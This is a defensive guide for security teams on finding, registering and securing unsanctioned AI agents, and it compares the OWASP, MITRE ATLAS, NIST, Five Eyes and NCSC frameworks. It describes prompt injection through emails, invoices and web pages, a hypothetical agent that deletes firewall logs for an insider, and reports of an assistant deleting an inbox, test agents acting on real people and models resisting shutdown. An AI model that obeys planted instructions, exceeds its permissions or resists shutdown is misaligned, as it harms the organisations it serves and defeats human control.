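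Responsibility for agents' access is also split among teams. In the Aembit survey, 28% said the security team led on it, 21% named developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% named the identity and access management team, even though it would normally create a new employee's account and close it when the employee leaves. Where nobody does this for agents, old accounts stay open and new agents reuse them.

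Some security leaders want business managers to take more responsibility for agents. Vivek Menon, CISO of the mobile advertising company Digital Turbine, argues in Insight's *Shadow Agents Are Already in Your Organization* that when an agent acts without human review, the head of operations, marketing or finance should own the risk. Nandakumara would hold the executive who approved an agent responsible for the outcome, and the CISO responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Either arrangement gives each agent in the register a clear owner. But the security team then depends on those managers to report the agents they deploy, and they are often the people under the most pressure to deploy them.

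The CISO may still have to answer for the result. Joe Sullivan, a former security chief at Uber, Cloudflare and Facebook, told CSO Online that boards and chief executives are now asking CISOs what AI is running inside the company and what it is doing.

### Whether blocking makes it worse

When security teams in Okta's survey found unapproved AI, they most often blocked access to it (35%), while 29% brought the tool under their own controls. Many people in the industry think blocking backfires. Vandy Hamidi, CISO of the accounting firm BPM, told CSO Online that a company that is slow to adopt AI "effectively forces the use of shadow AI." Barr also says that people will go around governance in general if it feels like a roadblock.

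Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) make the case at greater length in *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*. They work in the Office of the CISO at Google Cloud, which sells AI services to businesses. They think companies that tried to block chatbots often ended up with more hidden use, and they presume the same will happen with agents. The prediction is plausible, but they don't compare companies that block agents with companies that allow them. Hamidi is more disinterested, since Hamidi's employer doesn't sell AI security, but one CISO's experience is also weak evidence.

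The objection applies mainly to blocking tools. An employee who can't open one AI website at work can try another, or use a phone. Denying an agent credentials is harder to get around, because the employee can't easily find a second payment system. The retailer could let staff try any assistant they like and still refuse to give an unregistered agent a key that issues refunds. But the finance manager who already has such a key could lend it to an agent, so this works only if the company also deals with borrowed accounts.

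Even critics of blocking accept it in some cases. Hamidi tries to find out why employees wanted a tool and whether the firm already has an approved one that would meet their need. If the risk is high enough, Hamidi accepts shutting the tool down, even though the firm will lose some productivity.

### What differs from unsanctioned cloud software

Security teams have seen much of this before with shadow IT, in which employees have for years signed up for file-sharing and messaging services without asking. The causes were similar: the service was useful, approval was slow and signing up took a few minutes. One executive in the AWS interviews said that IT chiefs who had spent years on shadow IT were now facing the AI version at ten times the scale, though that figure is an impression rather than a measurement.

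An unregistered agent with access to a mailbox can read, send and delete messages without anyone choosing them. With an unapproved file-sharing service, the main danger is that an employee uploads confidential documents to a supplier nobody has checked, but the employee still has to choose each document. CSO Online reports that an employee at Meta asked an AI assistant to help manage her inbox, and it deleted the inbox instead. Revoking an agent's token prevents further actions but doesn't restore a deleted inbox or recall a sent email.

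Hidden software that takes actions isn't new either. A forgotten spreadsheet macro, a small program that automates steps in a spreadsheet, can corrupt a company's accounts for years, although the Cloud Security Alliance calls a hidden macro merely annoying in contrast to a hidden agent. But a macro repeats the steps its author wrote, and anyone who finds it can read them, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on text from strangers. To misuse a forgotten macro, an outsider usually has to get into the system where it runs or tamper with its input files. An outsider may be able to misuse a forgotten agent that reads the support mailbox just by sending it an email.

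## How deployment outran the security frameworks, and what they offer now

Many companies deployed agents before security bodies had published a list of their risks. In autumn 2025, 40% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata already had agents in production. OWASP released its top-ten list of agent risks that December, and governments followed in 2026 with requests for evidence, general guidance and interim advice. NIST, the US standards institute, still hasn't published the detailed security controls for agents that it proposed in August 2025.

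### Adoption and guidance side by side

Some work on agents began before the OWASP list. NIST's proposal of 14 August 2025 included separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents. In September, MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, added methods of attacking agents to ATLAS, its public database of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits Zenity, an agent security vendor, with helping to develop the additions.

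OWASP (2025) published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who started its older list of language-model risks, said that agents had moved "from experiments to real deployments" during the year. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security, which sells protection for non-human identities, thought agents in production were still at an early stage. The list came too late to guide the first deployments at organisations in the Strata survey that already ran agents, but most of those surveyed were not yet running any.

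A month later, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), dated 8 January, asked the public which threats to agents differ from those to ordinary software, how mature the defences were, and where established security practices might be unsuitable. That same month, 65% of respondents to the Token Security survey reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The share is probably lower among companies in general, but OWASP's list did not exist for most of the year the respondents described.

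NIST already knew a good deal about the threats, and its request listed attacks through data that a model reads or learns from, backdoors hidden in a model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. NIST wanted case studies and working methods, which it could get only from organisations that had deployed agents.

On 17 February, NIST launched a programme to develop standards for agents. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it described agents that could already work alone for hours, and it promised guidelines "in the months ahead". The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published their joint guidance on 1 May. Later that month, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported what people had told NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5). Respondents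 widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries were holding back adoption. Without those worries, deployment might have been even further ahead of the guidance.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after agents misbehaved in a government-backed safety test in July. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. One agent tried to attack an open-source software project and failed. The NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A week after the interim advice, Fisher's (2026) NIST blog post *Back to the Future* described businesses as "rapidly deploying agents".

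| Date | Adoption | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic introduces MCP | &nbsp; |
| August 2025 | &nbsp; | NIST proposes controls for agents |
| September–October 2025 | 40% of organisations in the Strata survey have agents in production | MITRE adds attacks on agents to ATLAS |
| December 2025 | &nbsp; | OWASP publishes its top ten for agents |
| January 2026 | 65% of respondents to the Token Security survey report an incident in the past year | NIST asks what the threats are |
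| February 2026 | Public MCP repositories hold 177,436 agent tools | NIST launches its standards initiative |
| May 2026 | &nbsp; | The Five Eyes agencies publish guidance; Riggs and colleagues summarise the replies to NIST |
| July 2026 | Monthly downloads of the main MCP developer kits near half a billion | &nbsp; |
| August 2026 | Fisher describes rapid deployment by businesses | The NCSC publishes interim advice |

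Late guidance doesn't excuse every badly secured agent. Least privilege is far older than language models, and NIST's January request noted that some organisations were already applying it to agents. The retailer didn't need a new framework to cap its agent's refunds. The delay better explains why threat inventories are missing, because until December 2025 security teams had no widely agreed list of risks to check each agent against.

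### What older frameworks take for granted

When a company gives a person or program an account, it is partly predicting how they will use it. The retailer trusts an accountant with the payment system because she has been trained and could lose her job for misusing it. It trusts its overnight backup program because an engineer has read the code. Neither reason applies to an agent, which chooses its own steps and may follow instructions in a stranger's email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

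The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed the insider. This makes it a confused deputy. A human technician might have questioned why someone outside the team wanted the logs deleted.

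Checking permissions only at start-up also works badly for agents, because the result can go out of date. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a central service holding the rules check every request afresh. The idea predates agents, and NIST already calls for it in its guidance on zero trust, an approach that gives programs no special access for being inside the company's network. On this point, common practice is further behind than the written frameworks.

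But a fresh check wouldn't have saved the firewall logs, because the update agent still had permission to delete them. The company would have needed to narrow that permission or require a person's approval. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until somebody has reviewed it.

Security reviews also tend to examine one product or connection at a time. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, several agents divide up a task, and a small flaw makes them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. A reviewer who examined each agent separately could miss this failure, because it depends on how the agents rely on and respond to one another.

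For such cases the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. It starts from losses the organisation wants to avoid, rather than from a list of parts. The retailer might start with the loss from refunding a thief. The team would then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing that the agent requests refunds, the payment system carries them out, and a manager approves the large ones. Next it would ask when each of those actions would be harmful, and what could lead to it. For example, a warehouse agent might wrongly report that a kettle was returned, causing the refund agent to request a refund the customer isn't owed. The method takes time and some training, so a team would probably reserve it for its most dangerous combinations of agents.

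### What OWASP and MITRE offer now

In late November 2026, OWASP's page for its agent list still carried the December 2025 edition, which is aimed at people who build agents, defend them or decide whether to use them. OWASP updated its separate list of language-model risks in August and published new parts of a guide to data security in November. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that in June it also formed an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with the problems security teams meet in practice.

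Many contributors to the agent list work for companies that sell agent security, and several used the OWASP announcement to promote their products. They may favour risks that those products address. But representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute sat on the board that reviewed the list, and a company can use it without buying anything. Unlike the sponsored surveys, the list does not estimate how many companies have a problem.

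MITRE's ATLAS goes into more detail. It groups attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. One tactic is "Resource Development", in which the attacker prepares what later stages of the attack will need. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques. By November there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and MITRE added more techniques for attacking agents in February 2026. Some of the increase comes from MITRE adding attacks that were already known, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers invent new ones.

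ATLAS can also help a team decide which attacks to take seriously. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. The lowest label, "feasible", means researchers have made the technique work in a study. The database also includes accounts of past cases and suggested defences.

In February, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) applied the database to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. Its researchers matched attacks on the agent to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order of the steps, and looked for techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks, so a defence there would help the retailer more than one that stops a single attack.

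Teams that already use ATT&CK, MITRE's larger database of attacks on ordinary computer systems, will find ATLAS familiar. MITRE cross-references some ATLAS entries to ATT&CK, which helps when an attacker uses a stolen password to reach an agent and then a prompt injection to control it. The ATT&CK release of 13 October 2026 also added AI-related techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

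### What governments offer now

NIST's SP 800-53 is a long catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems in general. A control overlay adapts it to one technology by selecting the relevant controls and adding instructions. An overlay for agents would be voluntary. It could specify which of the catalogue's account rules apply to the retailer's refund agent and how to apply them.

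NIST planned to release a first draft overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then cover other uses of AI one at a time. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, or systems that forecast or classify. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft for agents. The overlays for single agents and groups of agents are still only proposals, fourteen months after the concept paper.

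"Super intelligence" (SI) in that title is the US government's term for artificial intelligence, not a more powerful kind of AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told government departments to replace the old term with the new one, so an "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is an AI agent. NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so a team looking for guidance needs to search for both terms.

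NIST has made more progress on naming attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft dated 9 November, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. Comments close on 18 December. The draft should help organisations use the same name for the same attack, but the names could change before the final version.

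The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, but note that companies deploying such agents may also use them. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without anyone, including an attacker, having told it to. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss a refund that an attacker redirected through prompt injection.

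Two other NIST projects relate to agents less directly. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a series on agents' identities. A draft update of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage risks from AI in general, is dated 9 December (NIST, 2026).

The advice from Britain's NCSC is the most practical for a team about to launch an agent. It tells organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then work out what could go wrong with its prompts, tools, networks and services. It warns them not to rely only on safeguards built into the model, Infosecurity Magazine reports. For riskier agents, it recommends a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to what the task needs. The organisation should also name somebody responsible for the agent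 and be able to stop it immediately.

The NCSC's earlier summary of the Five Eyes guidance refers to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists the practices from it that the NCSC considers useful for agents, such as temporary credentials and incident plans. The NCSC also says an agent isn't ready if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" what it does. By that test, many of the companies that can't trace their agents' actions launched them too early.

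### Whether to extend the old frameworks or rethink them

Most respondents to NIST wanted it to build on what already exists. Riggs and colleagues found widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups asked NIST to link new guidance to its existing publications, and that TechNet, a technology trade group, called for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks". CCIA (2026), another trade group, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer.

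These groups represent technology companies, which would bear much of the cost of new rules. But there are good practical reasons to extend the old frameworks. Companies have already trained staff and auditors to use them, and a separate process for AI could leave gaps where agents meet ordinary software. If one team secures the refund agent and another secures the payment system, each may assume that the other has limited the refunds. The Five Eyes agencies, which have no product to sell, also advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks.

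Supporters of extension also accept that agents are different. CCIA names tool use and unpredictable output as risks that set agents apart from traditional software. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) similarly describes traditional security models as essential but unable to capture every way of attacking AI.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged NIST to address deeper problems of security and trustworthiness. Its filing cites work by Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down. Such a model could be dangerous even if no attacker reached it, so a control that only keeps intruders out would not help.

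Another objection is that certifying agents one at a time can miss harm that arises from how they interact. In certification, an assessor confirms that a product meets a standard. Suppose the retailer's warehouse agent reads courier messages and records returned goods, and the refund agent pays customers for those returns. One assessor finds that the warehouse agent can't move money, and another finds that the refund agent pays only for recorded returns. Both agents pass, but a fraudster who fools the warehouse agent with a fake courier message can still get a refund.

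The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept this objection but keep the old frameworks. They consider it insufficient to analyse components separately, and recommend adding the safety-engineering method. This seems the better position, because an organisation can keep its existing rules on accounts, logs and approvals while also examining what its agents can do together. Certificates are still useful, since a warehouse agent that fails its own test is a problem whichever agents it works with.

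People still disagree about whether extending the old frameworks goes far enough in practice. An overlay that only adjusts existing controls could leave out the interactions, and NIST hasn't published an agent overlay that would settle the question. Its plan for a separate multi-agent overlay suggests that it sees the problem. Nobody has yet compared companies that extended an old framework with companies that adopted a new one, so the argument rests on reasoning and hypothetical cases.

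### Choosing a framework for a first inventory

A team that wants to start this month can leave out anything unfinished or written mainly for AI developers. That leaves four documents to consider, plus NIST's draft as a reference for names:

| Framework | What it lists | For whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten of the most critical risks to agents | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | Risks outside the ten, and developments since December 2025 |
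| MITRE ATLAS | At least 84 attack techniques, with defences and past cases | Teams that detect, investigate or test attacks | Accidents with no attacker |
| Five Eyes guidance | Five groups of risks and more than a hundred practices | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | A detailed catalogue of attacks, or an order of priority for the practices |
| NCSC interim advice, in Infosecurity Magazine | Controls on autonomy, access and oversight | Organisations that build or run agents | A catalogue of threats |
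| Hamin, NIST draft | Named and classified attacks | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Final wording, and accidents with no attacker |

The Five Eyes guidance recommends OWASP's work and ATLAS for listing threats. It also warns that existing lists concentrate on weaknesses in language models, so they may miss some attacks unique to agents. The warning names ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list of language-model risks, but not OWASP's list for agents, which the agencies include among their further resources. It also slightly understates ATLAS's coverage, since MITRE had been adding attacks on agents since September 2025. The warning is still sensible, because any list can only cover attacks that somebody has already thought of.

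OWASP's list for agents is the best starting point for most teams, mainly because it is short. Suppose the retailer has twelve agents. Checking each one against ten risks means 120 questions, which two people could work through in about a week. Checking each against 84 ATLAS techniques would mean 1,008 questions, many of them about attacks on model training, which the retailer doesn't do. The shorter list will leave some gaps, but the team is more likely to finish checking every agent.

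The team should then go through the agents again using the Five Eyes risk groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. This adds only sixty questions and covers problems that people can miss when they focus mainly on attackers. The structural questions should cover agents that rely on each other, such as the retailer's warehouse and refund agents. The accountability questions should establish whether anyone could later find out who asked for an action.

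ATLAS becomes more useful once the team knows which agents it is most worried about. For the refund agent, a tester could look up and try the techniques that fit a malicious email, and an analyst could use the same entries to decide what to watch for in the logs. The NCSC's advice is a good source for the controls column of the inventory, particularly its call for a way to stop each agent immediately.

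Some organisations have reason to choose differently. A US government contractor that already reports against SP 800-53 should record the matching control beside each threat, so it can adopt an agent overlay if NIST publishes one. A bank whose analysts use ATT&CK every day may find it easier to begin with ATLAS. A company that trains its own highly capable agents also needs the incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA.

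## Finding the agents and recording what each can reach

A team needs a list of its agents before it can check them against OWASP's ten risks. It first has to decide what counts as an agent. It can then search the places where agents leave traces, estimate how many it has missed, and record what each agent it found can reach.

### Deciding what counts as an agent

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. It uses the term "AI component" for related software, such as a program that sends text to a model but has no tools.

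For a threat inventory, it is more useful to ask whether a model's output decides what the software looks up or does next than whether the model runs in a loop. Suppose a nightly script asks a model once about each invoice and pays the ones the model approves. Requiring a loop would leave this script out of the inventory, even though hidden text in an invoice could trigger a payment.

| Software | Agent? | Reason |
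|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only replies in text | No | A person decides what to do with the reply |
| Chatbot that can search the web | Yes | The model chooses what to look up, and a web page can contain planted instructions |
| Scheduled script that stores a model's summaries of product reviews | No | The script does the same thing with every summary |
| Scheduled script that pays the invoices a model approves | Yes | The model's answer decides whether money moves |
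| MCP server that no agent uses | No | It offers tools, but no model is choosing among them |

A chatbot that searches only public web pages needs just one short entry for the whole company. If it can also search company files, it needs a full entry, because a malicious page could get it to put confidential details into its next web search.

Components belong on a separate, shorter list because adding one tool can turn a component into an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a trusted registry of third-party components.

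The team also has to decide what counts as one agent. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's endpoint security software counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so a coding assistant on 40 developers' laptops would count as 40. In a threat inventory, one entry can cover all 40 if they have the same tools and access. If a developer has connected the assistant to the customer database, that copy needs its own entry.

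### Where to look

No single source covers every agent. The team can work through the sources below in order, but it should send out the staff declaration on the first day because replies take time.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider and access grants | Agents with permission to use a mailbox, calendar or files, and accounts for software | Agents that borrow an employee's login or use a key from elsewhere |
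| Software suppliers' admin consoles | Agents inside that supplier's product | Agents anywhere else |
| Cloud accounts | Agents on servers the company rents, and its use of hosted models | Accounts the company doesn't know about |
| Endpoint data from laptops and servers | Installed assistants and some running scripts | Short-lived scripts and agents on suppliers' servers |
| Network traffic | Connections to model providers | Models that run on the laptop itself |
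| Code repositories and MCP configuration files | Home-made agents and the tools they can call | Code that nobody saved to a repository |
| Spending records | Subscriptions and bills from model providers | Free tools, and agents included in existing software |
| Staff declaration | Agents that only their builder knows about | Agents that staff hide, forget or don't recognise as agents |

**Identity provider and access grants.** An identity provider handles employees' logins and often records the OAuth permissions they have given to other software. *Shadow AI Agents*, a guide from the vendor ScrambleID, suggests exporting these records and sorting them by date and breadth of access. The team should then look into any grant with no known owner that covers mail, files, calendars or the staff directory. A browser plug-in described in Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* can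 collect OAuth grants and label the ones that may belong to agents, but only in browsers that the company manages.

A list of grants can miss agents, because each grant records a person clicking "Allow". CloudEagle's *AI Governance*, also from a vendor, points out that an agent built inside software the company already pays for may involve no new login, purchase or consent. Such an agent still needs a credential, so the team should also list service accounts, API keys and bot users, and find out what uses each one.

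Some suppliers' admin consoles already list agents, with useful details about each. Okta's *AI agent discovery* describes software that connects to Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and AWS Bedrock and collects each agent's owner, status and permissions. Without such software, someone has to check each console separately. Speakeasy, another vendor, notes that the consoles for ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot don't show each other's users.

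**Cloud accounts.** The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 66% of respondents to the survey for Strata ran agents in public clouds and 37% ran them on their own premises. In each cloud account, the team can look for charges for hosted models and trace them to the server or scheduled job that made the calls. It should also look for stored keys to outside model providers, since an agent in one company's cloud can use another company's model.

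An ordinary software inventory of endpoints will show installed assistants. Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes a command that also checks the folders where well-known assistants keep their settings. Home-made agents are much harder to find. Canale and Soulis looked for six kinds of evidence on a Windows laptop and found all six for Claude Code. A short Python agent left only two of the six: a connection to a model provider and a program running commands.

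Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector that looks for this combination, among other signs. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Two simpler rules flagged programs that had a secure internet connection and ran commands, without checking what they were connected to. Each wrongly flagged four ordinary programs, including a routine software installation.

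The test conditions favoured the detector. Canale and Soulis used one laptop, scanned it seconds after each agent started, and had already corrected the detector after earlier runs. They found an agent that connected only now and then in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and one inside a virtual Linux system. An hourly scan could miss many home-made agents for the same reasons.

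Scanning laptops is also a form of staff monitoring. Canale and Soulis note that in France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing such monitoring. Even an hourly record of which tools are active can provide a timeline of someone's working day. The team should get legal advice before scanning and collect the names of tools, not prompts or files.

Network logs can show which machines contact model providers, but usually not which program did so. An approved application and an unapproved script that use the same provider look alike. Microsoft's network tool for finding unmanaged agents on laptops needs software on each device and the ability to inspect encrypted traffic. A company without both may prefer to check network traffic later.

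**Code repositories and configuration files.** The team can search its code for the names of model providers and their software libraries. It should also look for MCP configuration files, which list the servers an assistant can use. Some of these files, such as `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, are in a user's own folders, and others, such as `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json`, are inside projects. The detector that Canale and Soulis tested reads only the files in users' folders, so it misses servers that developers set up for a single project.

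A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone still uses the agent. On the test laptop, three AI tools had left folders behind after their owner removed them.

**Spending records.** Expense claims are most useful for finding someone to ask about a tool, because they don't show what it can reach. If a £20 monthly subscription appears on a marketing manager's card, the manager can show what the tool has access to.

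The company can ask employees to declare the agents they use, but some may have reason to keep quiet. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. The company should therefore promise not to punish anyone for an agent they declare by a certain date. Employees can fill in a short form saying what the agent does, whose account it uses and what it can change. The company should also leave declared agents running unless one poses an immediate danger, such as making payments without a limit. If the first people to reply lose their tools, their colleagues may decide not to declare theirs.

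The detector that Canale and Soulis built also shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent, though they haven't tested how employees respond.

### Estimating how many are still missing

Suppose a company much larger than the retailer runs two separate searches. A technical search finds 120 agents, and staff report 90. Sixty agents appear on both lists, so the company has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents.

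The technical search found 60 of the 90 declared agents, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the company's agents, then 120 is two thirds of the total:

120 × 90 / 60 = 180

About 30 agents are therefore missing from both lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate cases of disease. A Dutch study, *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, uses formulas that include a small correction and a margin of error. Applying them here gives a range of about 161 to 198 agents in total, or 11 to 48 missing from both lists.

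The method assumes that the number of agents and their identities stay the same between searches, so the company should run both within a week or two. The company also has to recognise when the same agent appears on both lists. If nobody notices that "svc-refund-02" on one list is "Refund Helper" on the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With 50 matches instead of 60, the estimate would be 216.

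The Dutch study lists two more conditions: the lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. A popular commercial assistant is easy to find in an admin console, and its users have little reason to hide it. A home-made script is more likely to be missing from both lists. The lists therefore share more agents than they would by chance, and because the formula divides by the number of shared agents, the estimate comes out too low.

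The company can check for this by splitting its results into types of agent. Suppose the same 150 agents divide like this:

| Type | Technical search | Staff declaration | On both lists | Estimated total | Seen | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 100 | 70 | 56 | 125 | 114 | 11 |
| Home-made agents | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| All agents, without splitting | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 | 150 | 30 |

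The two separate estimates add up to 225 agents, 45 more than before, and most of the missing ones are home-made. The estimate for home-made agents is very rough because it rests on only four matches, but it suggests where to search next.

Splitting the results doesn't help with agents that neither search could find. Suppose another 40 agents run in a forgotten cloud account, and the people who built them have left. Those agents wouldn't change either list or the estimate.

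Medical researchers have a similar problem when the same hospital doctors supply the data for both lists. A French review, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three sources. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that with only two lists, researchers can't test whether the lists are independent. A third list helps, but *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which considers the method for actions missing from agents' logs, notes that the count always depends on an assumption the data can't test.

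The company can at least avoid making its lists more dependent on each other. It shouldn't show staff the technical results before they reply, or use their replies to guide the technical search. An endpoint scan and a network log are a poor pair, because both miss agents on suppliers' servers. A technical search and a staff declaration are a better pair, since one can find an agent that the other misses. The company should also ask staff to declare approved products. If staff leave these out, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

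Even with these precautions, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The retailer has only about a dozen agents, too few for a useful estimate, so it would do better to investigate each unexplained credential.

### What to record about each agent

The team can start filling in the register before it finishes searching. In the first week, it needs enough information to judge how much damage each agent could do, whom to call and how to stop it. For the retailer's refund agent, the entry might look like this:

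| First-week field | Why the team needs it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Someone has to answer questions and agree to changes | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | The team can remove access that the purpose doesn't require | Handle refund requests that arrive by email |
| Whose credentials it uses | Shows whose name appears in the logs, and what else stops if the team revokes them | Its own service account |
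| Tools, with read or write rights | Sets the limit of what the agent can change | Reads email and accounts; issues refunds; sends replies |
| Data it can reach | Shows what could leak | Customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Sources of untrusted text | Shows where an attacker could plant instructions | Customers' emails and attachments |
| Off switch | Nobody should have to work this out during an emergency | Disable the service account; the on-call engineer has permission |

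The team should look up each agent's credentials and tools in the systems themselves, not rely only on the owner's description. The head of customer service may believe the agent can only read customer accounts when its credential also lets it edit them.

Keeping these fields in one entry makes dangerous combinations easier to spot. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a company has to ask whether an agent's tools and data, taken together, still fit its task. The refund agent needs to read accounts and write to customers, but it doesn't need to email a thousand account records to one address.

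The remaining fields can wait until the team has a basic entry for every agent:

| Later field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and supplier | Shows which company receives the data, and which agents to test again when a model changes |
| Memory | A false or malicious note can affect later runs |
| Other agents it can call | The agent may be able to cause harm through their access |
| Approval points | Show which actions wait for a person |
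| Logs | Determine whether anyone could reconstruct an incident |
| Review date | Tools and permissions change after approval |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs approval. So "The payment system holds any refund over £200 for a manager" is an approval point, but "Asks a manager if unsure" is not, because the model decides whether it is unsure. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs, so the log field should record whether the agent can alter them.

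The team can add more detail about tools later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the name, version, permissions and hash of each MCP server. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed hash can reveal that somebody has replaced the server's software. The paper doesn't provide a tool for collecting this information.

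A spreadsheet is enough for the retailer. Larger organisations often spread their records across several systems. In the Strata survey, 60% kept agent records in a custom or standalone database and 42% in an identity provider, so at least some used both. One of these systems has to be the official register, or staff won't know which to trust when the records conflict. The register should list where each key is stored but never the key itself. Few people should have access to the register, because it would help an attacker choose a target.

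### AgentRiskBOM, a published format

A company with hundreds of agents may want a format that software can read and check. In June, Dutta and Moharir (2026) proposed one in *AgentRiskBOM*. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check whether they are running a library with a known flaw. AI bills of materials similarly list models and training data. Neither normally records what an agent has permission to do.

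The AgentRiskBOM schema, which defines the fields and the form each must take, has ten groups:

| Group | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose and version |
| Model | Supplier, version and where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Hashes of the prompts and which inputs the agent trusts |
| Tools | Source, permissions and effects |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity and how long the agent keeps data |
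| Orchestration | Maximum number of steps, network access and sandboxing |
| Autonomy and authority | Approval points and emergency stop |
| Links between agents | Delegation and shared memory |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals |
| Provenance | Who or what created the record, and when |

Most of these overlap with the register's thirteen fields. The choice between "unknown" and "not applicable" is worth copying into a spreadsheet, because a blank memory field could mean either that the agent has no memory or that nobody has checked.

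Dutta and Moharir tried the schema on 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistant Aider and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT. All 13 records passed the schema's automatic checks. They then wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice each kind of risk. For "unsafe external action", for example, the reviewer would need to know what a tool can change and whether a person has to approve it.

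AgentRiskBOM had the necessary fields for all the categories that applied to the 13 agents. A view modelled on existing AI component lists had them for 20.9% of those categories, and one modelled on existing software component lists had them for 10.5%.

These percentages are weak evidence because Dutta and Moharir chose the risk categories, the fields each category required and the fields in their own schema. One category was "missing approval", which a reviewer can notice only if the record has a field for approvals. AgentRiskBOM has such a field and the older lists don't. A test covering outdated libraries, software licences and the origin of training data would have favoured the older lists. In a separate feature comparison, Dutta and Moharir gave their own schema no credit for recording where training data came from and only half credit for listing software components.

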